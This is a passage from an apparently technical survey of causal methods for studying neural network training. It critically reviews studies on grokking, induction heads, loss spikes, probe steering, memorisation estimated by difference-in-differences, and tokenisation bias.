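In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained networks of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. The main measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a network's activations effectively occupy. It is 1 if the activations all lie along a single line and rises as they spread more evenly over more directions.

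In every network and for every task, this number fell sharply between about steps 200 and 1,000, then recovered. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed, the number reached its low point before the model learned the task.

But any task that takes more than 1,000 steps to learn will follow an event that always happens before step 1,000, so the perfect record mainly shows that these three tasks are slow to learn. Elsewhere, Billa reports a rate of 89% at two of the model sizes, which would be eight of nine combinations if all three difficulty levels are counted. The exception is probably single-digit multiplication, which the models of those two sizes learned by steps 900 and 500, while the collapse was under way.

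The order also depends on what counts as learning. If learning means that the probability given to the correct answer has moved halfway from its initial to its final level, the low point came before learning in only 22% of cases at the second-largest size. Billa rejects that definition because the networks still got at most about 15% of answers right at the halfway point.

The depth of the collapse did not predict timing well either. It separated slow tasks from fast ones, but within each group it ordered tasks no better than chance. To look for a causal role, Billa froze one layer during the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the input layer made the network learn addition 8,000 steps sooner in one run, but later in a run with another seed. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence for the pattern of collapse across layers.

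The study also covers Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. The largest one tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, slowly learned a logical deduction task, reaching 24% accuracy at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa reports that the collapse came about 49,000 steps before this ability emerged, but the low point was at step 32, and activations for seven easier benchmarks collapsed in the same early period. In a smaller Pythia model, activations for the deduction task collapsed at the same step and to a similar depth, yet accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Using the collapse to predict that this model would learn the task would have given a false alarm.

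### Compression that comes after grokking

A related measure can change in the opposite order. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined the effective rank of the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into a vector. Researchers sometimes measure this rank at the moment of grokking and treat it as the complexity of the network's solution. Truong kept training simple networks without attention for 200,000 steps and found that the rank kept falling long after test accuracy had risen. At grokking, the rank was three to five times its final value in these networks, and 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers.

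In the simple networks, the rank settled about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, which was about as long as the network had taken to grok. Measuring the rank too early can hide real differences between networks. Two groups of networks, whose overall weight sizes were held at slightly different levels, had ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking. After long training, one group's rank was still about 42, while the other's had dropped to about 12.

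The order of events partly depends on the architecture. In one type of transformer, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time of grokking. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, reduced this to 25%. The comparison used few seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same measurement may change mostly before grokking in one network and mostly after it in another.

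Truong also corrects an earlier result from the same project. With four or five levels of weight size, the time at which the rank settled had seemed to follow the level, with a correlation of up to 0.95, but with seven and nine levels the correlations were 0.18 and 0.29. The audit still cites the lead of about 1,700 steps from the first version of the synchronisation study as an example of a measure that changes before grokking, although Sivasankar no longer relies on that figure.

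### Transfer entropy across training sweeps

*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) applies transfer entropy to the training record itself, whereas the studies above compare dates. The classifier is a tensor network, a structure borrowed from quantum physics that links small blocks of numbers in a chain. It has a separate part, called a mask, for each of three classes. The masks learned to recognise dresses, sneakers and bags in images of 6 by 6 pixels in one experiment, and types of farmland in satellite data in the other.

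For each mask and pixel, Pomarico and colleagues recorded a quantity called magnetisation, which reflects how the pixel contributes to the decision. They took one value per training sweep, a pass along the chain and back. This gave 36 time series per mask in the clothing experiment. They then estimated the transfer entropy from every series in one mask to every series in another, using histories of one to ten sweeps, and averaged the 1,296 results for each pair of masks. Their estimator uses the distance from each data point to its fourth-nearest neighbour to judge how densely the points are packed, instead of sorting them into bins.

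The clearest result in the clothing experiment was the transfer from the sneaker mask to the dress mask, which was higher than the transfer between the corresponding masks in the satellite experiment, with a z-score of about 1.5. Restricting the average to strongly magnetised pixels raised the z-score to 2.8. Pomarico and colleagues concluded that the sneaker mask drives the dress mask.

A z-score of 1.5 would not pass the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. It also compares two datasets, when the test should compare the observed transfer with what unlinked masks would produce. The satellite experiment cannot serve as a null control, because nobody knows whether its masks influence one another. The z-score also uses the spread across pairs of pixels from the same training run, not across independent runs.

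Drift is the larger problem. Both masks went from little structure to strong magnetisation around sweep 10, and the sneaker mask changed a few sweeps before the dress mask. Suppose two unconnected series each switch once from 0 to 1 in a record of 100 sweeps, X at sweep 10 and Y at sweep 12. While Y is still 0, it is more likely to switch at the next sweep if X has already switched. The transfer entropy is therefore about 0.03 bits from X to Y and zero from Y to X. This asymmetry reflects only the order in which the series switched, but it could be mistaken for one-way influence.

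Pomarico and colleagues describe no correction for drift, no surrogate test and no null control. They could build a control by training the classifier several times and pairing the sneaker mask from one run with the dress mask from another, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did with their learning agents. If sneakers are easier to learn, the sneaker mask will tend to change first in every run, and pairs from different runs will show about the same transfer as pairs from the same run.

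## Changing the suspected cause and training again

A researcher who suspects that the sneaker mask drives the dress mask could train the classifier again with the sneaker mask frozen and see whether the dress mask still develops at the same point in training. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so the researcher can repeat the original run with only that change. Any difference between the two runs is then an effect of the change, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The researcher still needs to repeat the comparison with several seeds, because networks that start from different weights may respond differently.

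However, the alteration may change more than the suspected cause. An intervention is clean if it affects the outcome only through the suspected cause, which is hard to achieve. For example, a researcher who thinks that large weights delay grokking might strengthen the weight decay and see the network grok sooner. Stronger decay makes the weights smaller, but it also removes the memorised solution faster and makes each update larger relative to the weights. Any of these effects could explain the earlier grokking. The experiment behind the withdrawn synchronisation claim did not alter the suspected cause at all.

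### Holding the size of the weights fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to separate the effect of weight decay from that of the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. They first trained two-layer networks on modular addition without intervening. With a modulus of 59, the networks grokked when the norm had fallen to about 55, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. Under stronger weight decay, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the grokking time sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed at about 49. It therefore looked as if the norm had to fall to a threshold before a network could grok.

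To test this, they waited until a network had memorised its training set, then multiplied all its weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen level. The runs they compared had the same initial weights, training pairs and history up to that point. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking over 16 seeds.

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
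|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at all four levels, so 55 is not a threshold, but a higher norm delayed grokking. Let ρ be the held norm divided by the usual norm at grokking. For values of ρ from 0.85 to 1.25, the time to grok was proportional to e^(7.6ρ), so each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled it.

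No network held at a norm of 71.0 with the lower learning rate grokked in the first 20,000 steps. An earlier version of the experiment stopped there, and the team concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. The same doubt applies to any experiment that reports prevention, because training may have stopped before a delayed outcome could appear.

Holding the norm at its usual level caused no delay, so the repeated rescaling is not itself the cause. Rescaling the weights once and then leaving them alone changed the grokking time by only about 15%. However, a larger norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, and *What can grokking teach us about learning under nonstationarity?* (Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ratio is what matters. The table gives a reason to doubt that the ratio explains the delay. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 shrinks the relative update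 by about a third and lengthens the wait 19-fold at the lower learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to an eighth shrinks the relative update much more, but lengthens the wait by a factor of 3.2 at most.

The separation from weight decay is less complete. Truong and colleagues argue that weak weight decay cannot explain the long delays, because no weight decay setting takes a network to norms of 63 to 71. But they compared only settings of 1 and above, and elsewhere they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63.

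The effect also depends on the architecture. In a small attention model without layer normalisation, the exponent was about 15 instead of 7.6. Layer normalisation makes a network's output insensitive to the scale of most of its weights. In a model with layer normalisation, holding one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Most language models use some form of normalisation, so the exponential relationship may not carry over to them.

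### Keeping the activations spread out

Truong is also the first author of *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different cause. The study measured spectral entropy, or how evenly a network's activations spread over the available directions. This measure resembles RankMe, which Billa used. It is 1 if the activations spread equally in all directions and 0 if they lie along a single line. In all ten one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, entropy fell sharply before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

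They also report a threshold of 0.609 that entropy crosses before a network groks. This is the average entropy at grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so a network that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed the threshold.

To keep the entropy high, they replaced a tenth of each example's activation with that of another example before computing the loss. All ten networks still grokked, but after an average of 19,420 steps instead of 14,360 (p = 0.044). In a second version with 30 seeds, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm changed as it had in the unaltered runs. Twenty-eight of these networks grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps (p = 0.00005). They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the weight norm, is the main cause of the delay.

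Mixing makes the task harder whatever its effect on the entropy, because the network must predict one answer from an activation that is partly about another pair of numbers. According to the study, mixing could also alter the gradients and the optimiser's internal estimates. A fairer test would compare mixing with equally disruptive noise that leaves the entropy unchanged.

The results also cast doubt on the claim that falling entropy is necessary for grokking. According to the study, mixing kept the entropy from dropping below the threshold, yet all ten networks grokked. If the entropy stayed above the threshold in every network, and not just on average, then crossing it cannot be necessary.

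The evidence that low entropy is not sufficient is better. When a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention, was trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The study suggests that such networks lack the built-in tendencies this task needs. But networks of the same general type grokked at the same modulus in the weight-norm study, so the failure probably has more to do with the particular network or its training settings.

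The norm and entropy results are compatible. A delay at a matched norm shows that mixing has some effect other than through the norm. The norm can still have an effect of its own, and the experiments that held it fixed found a large one. Measuring entropy in those networks would show whether the norm acts partly through entropy.

### Blocking some directions of change

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* includes interventions related to its curvature signal. The signal measures how far apart the weights end up when they are updated on two batches of data in one order and, from the same starting point, in the reverse order. If the gradient were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference, so a large gap is a sign of curvature. In modular arithmetic, the gap lies almost entirely outside the few main directions in which the weights move during training.

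The suppression experiments either removed or penalized the part of each gradient at right angles to those main directions. The experiments meant to boost curvature either added noise at right angles to the gradient or pushed the weights once along the direction of the gap. Altered and unaltered runs began from the same weights.

In modular arithmetic, both kinds of suppression prevented grokking within the training budget, while neither kind of boost changed its timing. Movement outside the main directions was therefore necessary for grokking within that budget, but extra curvature was not sufficient to make grokking happen sooner. The suppression results alone might have led someone to expect that a boost would work.

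The other two tasks gave different results. On Dyck, where the network predicts how deeply brackets are nested, the push cut the time to grok from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and removing the sideways part of the gradient raised it to 4,500. On SCAN, where the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the push stopped the network from grokking within the budget, while the noise reportedly made it grok 32% sooner.

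That 32% is doubtful. The network with added noise grokked at about step 8,500, and the study compares it with its fastest unaltered run, which took about 9,500 steps, so the gain is about 11%. A 32% gain would require a baseline of about 12,500 steps. Other unaltered SCAN runs in the same study, at the same learning rate, grokked after 6,500 to 7,200 steps.

The suppression results are firmer but harder to interpret, because a network whose weights can move in only a few directions may be unable to learn much that is new, whatever role curvature plays. Removing an equally large part of the gradient at random would help show whether these particular directions matter.

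### Imposing a structure on the activations

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, changed which examples the network learned to treat as similar. He trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that rewarded similar activations for examples in the same group and different activations for examples in different groups. The true version grouped pairs of numbers with the same sum. The "sibling" version grouped pairs with the same difference, which is a real pattern but the wrong one for addition. The third version used random groups with the same distribution of sizes. Each run lasted up to 50,000 passes through the training set.

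| Training | Runs that grokked | Median time relative to the same seed without the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Grouped by sum | 22 of 30 | 0.80 to 1.22, depending on strength |
| Grouped by difference | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 | none grokked |
| Ordinary, with the weight norm copied from the sum runs | 0 of 15 | none grokked |

The contents of the groups mattered, since the extra term had the same form in all three versions. Howe attributes the results to the features that each grouping needs. The sum and the difference both depend on the wave-like patterns that networks use for modular addition, and differ only in how they combine them. A network can satisfy a random grouping only by memorising it. Grouping by difference therefore let the network generalise, but didn't help it do so sooner.

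The true grouping sped up grokking at the median only at its highest strength, and the effect varied between networks. One network grokked after 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but two of the ten did not grok within the training budget. Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network takes to form the right structure. The experiment supports the narrower claim that some structures block grokking and the right one can speed it up.

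The last row of the table shows a test of whether the weight norm explains these results. Grouping by sum raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe copied each run's norm, epoch by epoch, onto an ordinary run with the same seed, and none of those runs grokked. At such high norms, the ordinary networks became more than 99% confident, and test accuracy did not improve. The extra term kept confidence at around 60% to 70%, even with random groups. A high norm can therefore have very different effects depending on the rest of the loss, so the exponential relationship from the weight-norm study applies only to ordinary training.

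When Howe combined the true grouping with a norm held at 45, all ten networks grokked, with a median speed-up of 8.6-fold over ordinary training at its natural norm. A low norm speeds up grokking by itself, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the grouping. The right comparison would be ordinary training with the norm also held at 45.

The four studies attribute the delay to different causes, but a delay can have several causes, and each experiment shows only that its own alteration changed the timing. Researchers would have to vary the suspected causes independently in the same networks to rank them.

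### Induction heads and in-context learning

The same question arises for abilities that appear together in larger models. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, so if "Marie Curie" appears earlier in a text and the model has just read "Marie" again, the head makes "Curie" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read to predict what comes next. Part of the evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appear abruptly at the same stage of training, though a common cause could also explain that timing.

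"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore tested the suspected cause by changing the architecture. An induction head normally needs two layers, because a head in one layer records which word came before each position and a head in a later layer uses that record. In the altered models, a head could use the preceding position directly, so one layer was enough. One-layer models then showed an abrupt improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and in larger models the improvement came earlier. This is much stronger evidence than the fact that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. But direct access to the preceding word may also help a model in other ways, so induction heads may not account for the whole effect.

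Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in finished models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, rather than on induction heads. The difference was clearest in larger models. Many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads may therefore help in-context learning to develop, even if the finished model relies mainly on function-vector heads.

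In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to find the training samples that contributed most to induction heads. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much each training sample affects a chosen quantity. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original seeds and data order. In some runs they cancelled the gradients from the most influential samples, and in others they repeated those samples. They changed at most 10% of the samples in the period when the heads form.

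Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions, and their scores still rose when the researchers cancelled the gradients from 95% of the samples. The influential samples therefore affect how quickly induction heads form, but the heads can form without most of them.

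In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link, but accept that hidden common causes remain possible. The altered data is an obvious candidate. Repetitive text could teach a model to use earlier words through induction heads and other mechanisms, so removing it could weaken both the heads and in-context learning even if neither affected the other. Disabling the heads in the retrained models would help show how much of the change in in-context learning depends on them.

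Their measure also differs from Yin and Steinhardt's. It compares the loss at the 500th token of a text with the average loss over the first 50 tokens, while Yin and Steinhardt tested whether a model could learn a task from examples. Induction heads could be important for the first measure but less important for the second.

### Loss spikes

The engineer in the opening example saw the gradient grow 30 steps before the loss jumped. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues studied a similar sequence in models that match images with captions (*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, 2023). They trained the models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. If the gradients suddenly grow, the average lags behind and the update becomes too large.

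Wortsman and colleagues tracked the ratio between the current gradients and these running estimates. The ratio should stay near 1, but in the layer that first processes the image, it jumped between one and eight steps before the loss jumped. This sequence occurred far more often than they estimated it would by chance, so the ratio is a useful warning. However, a change in the data could still have caused both jumps.

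They then changed the optimiser so that it takes smaller steps whenever the ratio rises above 1. This avoided the loss spikes in their largest model and worked better than capping the gradient. The change is close to a clean intervention because it does not affect the data and alters the updates only when the running estimates are too low.

The experiment does not explain why the gradients grew. Unusual data may still start the sequence, with the oversized update as the mediator. If the engineer reruns training from the checkpoint with smaller updates and the jump disappears, the update was part of the cause, even if corrupted text set it off.

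### Readable long before steerable

Researchers can also intervene on saved checkpoints without training again. In steering, they add a chosen direction to a model's activations and observe whether the output changes. The direction can come from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information, such as the correct answer, from the activations. If the model uses that information in the form that the probe detects, adding the probe's direction should change the model's answers.

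Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The models chose between answers in simple, controlled tasks. By step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint tested, the probes predicted the target with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' answers took much longer to reflect the target. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers was 0.52 at the first checkpoint and passed 0.9 only at the last, step 143,000.

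In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering equally hard in random directions. In four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer less likely. It made the correct answer more likely only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 tests would pass the cut-off by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence that steering worked even briefly.

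Xun describes this as a lag between reading and steering, but steering was still not reliably effective at the last checkpoint, so the experiment did not show the lag ending. Measurement noise in the two largest models was also greater than the largest effect seen in any model, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

The failure at late checkpoints is more informative than the failure at early ones, because an early model that cannot yet answer the question may have no mechanism for steering to act on. By the end of training, the largest model usually ranked the right answer higher, yet pushing along the probe's direction still made no detectable difference. The probe's direction accurately predicts the answer but has little or no effect on it. The model may still use the same information at another layer or in another direction, which this intervention did not change.

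## Estimating the effect of training data from the order in which it was seen

Retraining with altered data, as Chen, Luo and Pan did to study induction heads, costs too much for most large models. But an ordinary training run already contains such a comparison. The run usually uses each text once, in a random order fixed beforehand, so by step 50,000 the model has trained on a random selection of the texts and not yet on the rest. This is a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances divide cases into comparable groups without the researcher's intervention.

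Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this comparison to measure memorisation, which they define as the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. They measure ability by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, so values closer to zero are better. Let g be the step at which the run uses text x, and c a later checkpoint. Write Y_c(x; g) for the log-likelihood of x at checkpoint c, and Y_c(x; ∞) for what it would have been if the run had never used x. Then

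memorisation of x at checkpoint c = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

A researcher can measure the first term but not the second, because this run did use x. They can estimate the second from other texts, but only on average. The method therefore estimates how strongly a model memorised a group of texts that the run used at about the same time, and cannot show whether it memorised any particular one.

### Difference-in-differences

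Suppose a researcher measures the average log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) for two groups of texts, just before step g and again at checkpoint c:

| | Before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the run used at step g | −3.0 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Texts the run never used | −3.1 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 nats per token, which makes each token about 35% more probable. The change of 0.6 alone would be too large an estimate, because the model was improving on all text. The gap of 0.4 at checkpoint c would also be too large, because the used texts were already easier by 0.1 before the run reached them. Economists call the double subtraction difference-in-differences. With a bar for the average over a group, the formula is

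effect = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

The subtraction removes any influence that raises both groups equally, even if nobody has measured it. For example, predictions often improve on all text when the schedule lowers the learning rate. That improvement appears in both rows of the table, so it cancels out. A regression on a single run could not isolate the learning rate in this way.

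The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the model would have improved as much on the used texts as on the unused ones if it had not been trained on them. In the example, its score on the used texts would have gone from −3.0 to −2.7. A researcher can check whether the two groups' scores moved together before step g, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the training. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is easy to accept here.

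If the training order is shuffled at random and the unused texts come from the same source, the simple gap at checkpoint c is also right on average. Lesci and colleagues prefer the double subtraction because it allows for one group being harder to predict than the other, and because it is usually more precise. If a text's log-likelihoods at the two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the simple gap, or one tenth of it when ρ = 0.95.

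*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter definition of memorisation, under which an effect of 0.3 might not count. On this definition, memorisation begins only when the loss on a text falls below the lowest level the model would ever reach without training on it. If the used texts would eventually have reached −2.3 without the model training on them, a value of −2.4 would not yet count. In the same training records, the choice of definition changed when strings counted as memorised and in what order.

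### Memorisation in the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same texts in the same order. They took a checkpoint every thousand steps up to step 95,000, the end of the first pass through the data. They grouped the texts used between consecutive checkpoints, sampled 100 from each group, and added 2,000 texts from a validation set that the models never trained on. The result was a panel, a table with a row for each text and a column for each checkpoint.

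The models memorised every group to some degree at first. The effect then shrank, and on average levelled off after about 25,000 steps. It was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. At step 95,000, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the model had memorised the most recent groups best. But with only 100 texts per group, a small remaining effect could easily go undetected. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those from the 12-billion-parameter model well.

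The initial effect was larger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate strengthens memorisation of each text but also overwrites earlier texts faster. This is plausible, but their design does not test it. The shuffle determined which texts the run used at step 10,000 and which at step 80,000, so the difference in memorisation between those steps was caused by timing. But by step 80,000 the model had also learned far more language, which could change how much it memorises from a text. Separating this from the effect of the learning rate would require runs with different learning-rate schedules.

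### Later evidence on order and forgetting

These results disagreed with those of the paper that introduced the models. *Pythia* (2023) tested whether models memorise later texts more. It counted a text as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised texts were spread evenly through training, so order seemed to matter little. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of the measures and statistics used. A text can become more probable without the model reproducing it exactly, so a test of exact reproduction can miss the effect of training on it.

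In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) correlated the log-likelihood of training texts under a model with the step at which a training run used them. If the order was random, a model from an unrelated run should show no correlation, which gives the test an exact p-value. In Pythia models and in OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts they were far larger than chance would explain. The order of the first pass was still detectable in an OLMo model that had since trained on another 544 billion tokens. Some of the groups that seemed forgotten in the Pythia panel may therefore have left small traces.

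Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard the two studies as confirming the original Pythia hypothesis. Both studies mainly measured probabilities, so the confirmation applies to those. The texts a model can recite word for word may still come evenly from all of training.

Models also forget texts in experiments where researchers choose when to insert them. In *Hubble* (2025), models that received the inserted texts only early in training did worse on memorisation tests than models that received them late. Even after 256 repetitions of a passage, memorisation began to fade once the insertions stopped.

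In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The control was the official run, which used the same data in the same order except for the replacements. For each document, they took the difference in log-likelihood between the two runs, then subtracted the held-out partner's difference from the inserted document's. This is the same double subtraction, with two runs in place of two checkpoints.

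For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single insertion raised the log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. The true share is probably lower, because the checkpoints came an average of 495 updates after the insertions and therefore missed the real peak. The Pythia panel has the same weakness because its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

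Despite this forgetting, a document's effect at the end of the OLMo stage depended only weakly on when the model saw it. The learning rate was higher for early documents, so a larger initial effect may have made up for more forgetting. The learning rate falls to zero in this stage, whereas Pythia's first pass ended with a third of the training left. That could explain why the most recent texts stood out more in Pythia.

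An average decay curve also hides differences between texts. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) shows mathematically that forgetting depends on how many steps follow and on how similar the later texts are to the memorised one. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that updates from other data tend to overwrite memorised sequences that occur more than five times in Pythia's training set, but have little effect on rarer ones on average. This may be why the more frequent sequences need repetition. They agree that larger models forget less, but dispute an earlier finding that larger models memorise faster. They studied 32 sequences of each kind and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, so actual training may have differed.

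### What would break the comparison

Duplicated text can bias the estimate in either direction. If a training text has copies later in the training data and the validation texts do not, the estimated effect of its first use includes the effect of the copies. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the Pythia models trained on data without near-duplicates. If the training data instead contain near-copies of validation texts, the model improves on the validation group whenever it trains on a near-copy. The estimator subtracts that improvement and so underestimates memorisation.

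A non-random order can break parallel trends. Suppose most of the computer code comes at the end of a training run. If the model's predictions of unseen code would have improved by 0.5 while its predictions of validation texts improved by 0.3, the estimate for the code would be 0.2 too high. The researcher also needs an accurate record of the order. Lesci and colleagues left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the documented order. Kuditipudi and colleagues later found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the supposedly deduplicated version of this model had trained on the data with duplicates.

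Training on one text can also help the model memorise another. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that a model memorised with the help of overlapping text. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that part of the training, the model no longer memorised 167 of them.

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) estimates memorisation by randomly choosing which documents to repeat. It accepts that influence between texts violates its assumptions, but argues that this may be tolerable because a single text usually has little effect on a model. However, small effects can add up. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted documents made up only 0.135% of the tokens, yet arXiv papers that neither run had used gained 0.042 nats per token. The effect of inserting a particular arXiv paper was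 only 0.023. If the inserted papers shared the general gain, comparing the two models without the held-out partners would have overstated the effect almost threefold.

The double subtraction removes this kind of help when both groups receive it equally, as they should on average after a random shuffle. The subtraction fails if the used texts resemble one another more than they resemble the validation texts, for example because the used texts all come from one website.

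### A cutoff in the tokeniser's vocabulary

The way a tokeniser is built allows another comparison. A tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, it becomes a single token, and if not, it might become "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much having a string of letters in the vocabulary changes the probability that a trained model gives to those letters.

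Common algorithms build a tokeniser's vocabulary one item at a time. Byte-pair encoding, for example, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose beforehand. With a limit of 32,000, the items ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally frequent, but only the first gets its own token. Comparing items near the cutoff is therefore less misleading than comparing all strings in the vocabulary with all those outside it, since the vocabulary favours frequent strings.

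The 2025 study used a regression discontinuity design, fitting a line that relates log-probability to rank and estimating the jump at the cutoff. The main assumption is continuity, meaning that without the cutoff the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank. If so, only the difference in tokenisation can explain a sudden jump. The team had to train its own models because developers rarely publish which items ranked just after the cutoff.

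In a model with 57 million non-embedding parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The difference of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The effect dropped early in training and then grew, although a perfect model would show no effect.

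The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 items around the cutoff, but settled once the window included at least 1,000 on each side. Strictly, the estimate applies only to strings near the cutoff, as very common words might gain more or less from having their own token.

### The same logs in a Granger test

A Granger test on the Pythia panel would instead take Y to be the average log-likelihood of one group of texts, and X to be 1 in the interval when the run trained on them and 0 otherwise. Because X equals 1 only once, the test could not distinguish the effect of the texts from that of anything else that happened in the same interval. Y is also non-stationary, like the loss.

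Adding the validation group as a third series would help only partly. The standard regressions include only its past values, so they don't account for a change that affects both groups within the same interval, such as a cut in the learning rate. Difference-in-differences subtracts the validation group's change over that same interval, and it doesn't require the series to be stationary as long as both groups drift together.

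The Granger result would also be about prediction, whereas the 0.3 nats in the worked example estimates the effect of training on the texts compared with leaving them out. Pearl writes this kind of quantity with do(). This interpretation depends on the random shuffle, just as the tokenisation estimate depends on a cutoff fixed in advance, because time order alone would not justify either.

These designs work only for causes that the training set-up assigned in a suitable way. Gradient size was not assigned at random, so they cannot show whether a large gradient made the engineer's loss jump. But a shuffle does randomize when corrupted documents arrive. If a run contains many of them, the engineer could compare the change in loss on held-out text after steps with and without corrupted documents. This would estimate the harm the documents do, but not how much of it comes from the larger gradient.

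## Activations of a running language model as time series

At every token, each layer of a trained language model produces a list of activations, often several hundred or several thousand numbers long. These activations form time series in which lags are measured in tokens.

Individual numbers in the list are hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert the list into features. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is zero for most tokens. One feature might be active on legal vocabulary and another on dates.

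To run a Granger test between two features, X and Y, a researcher would record both over many texts and fit the usual pair of regressions, with one row per token. The lags must not cross document boundaries. Because the features are usually zero, the errors are far from normally distributed, so a surrogate test is safer than the standard F threshold. The researcher could make the surrogates by pairing Y with the X series from another document, matching them by token position.

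### What the architecture settles in advance

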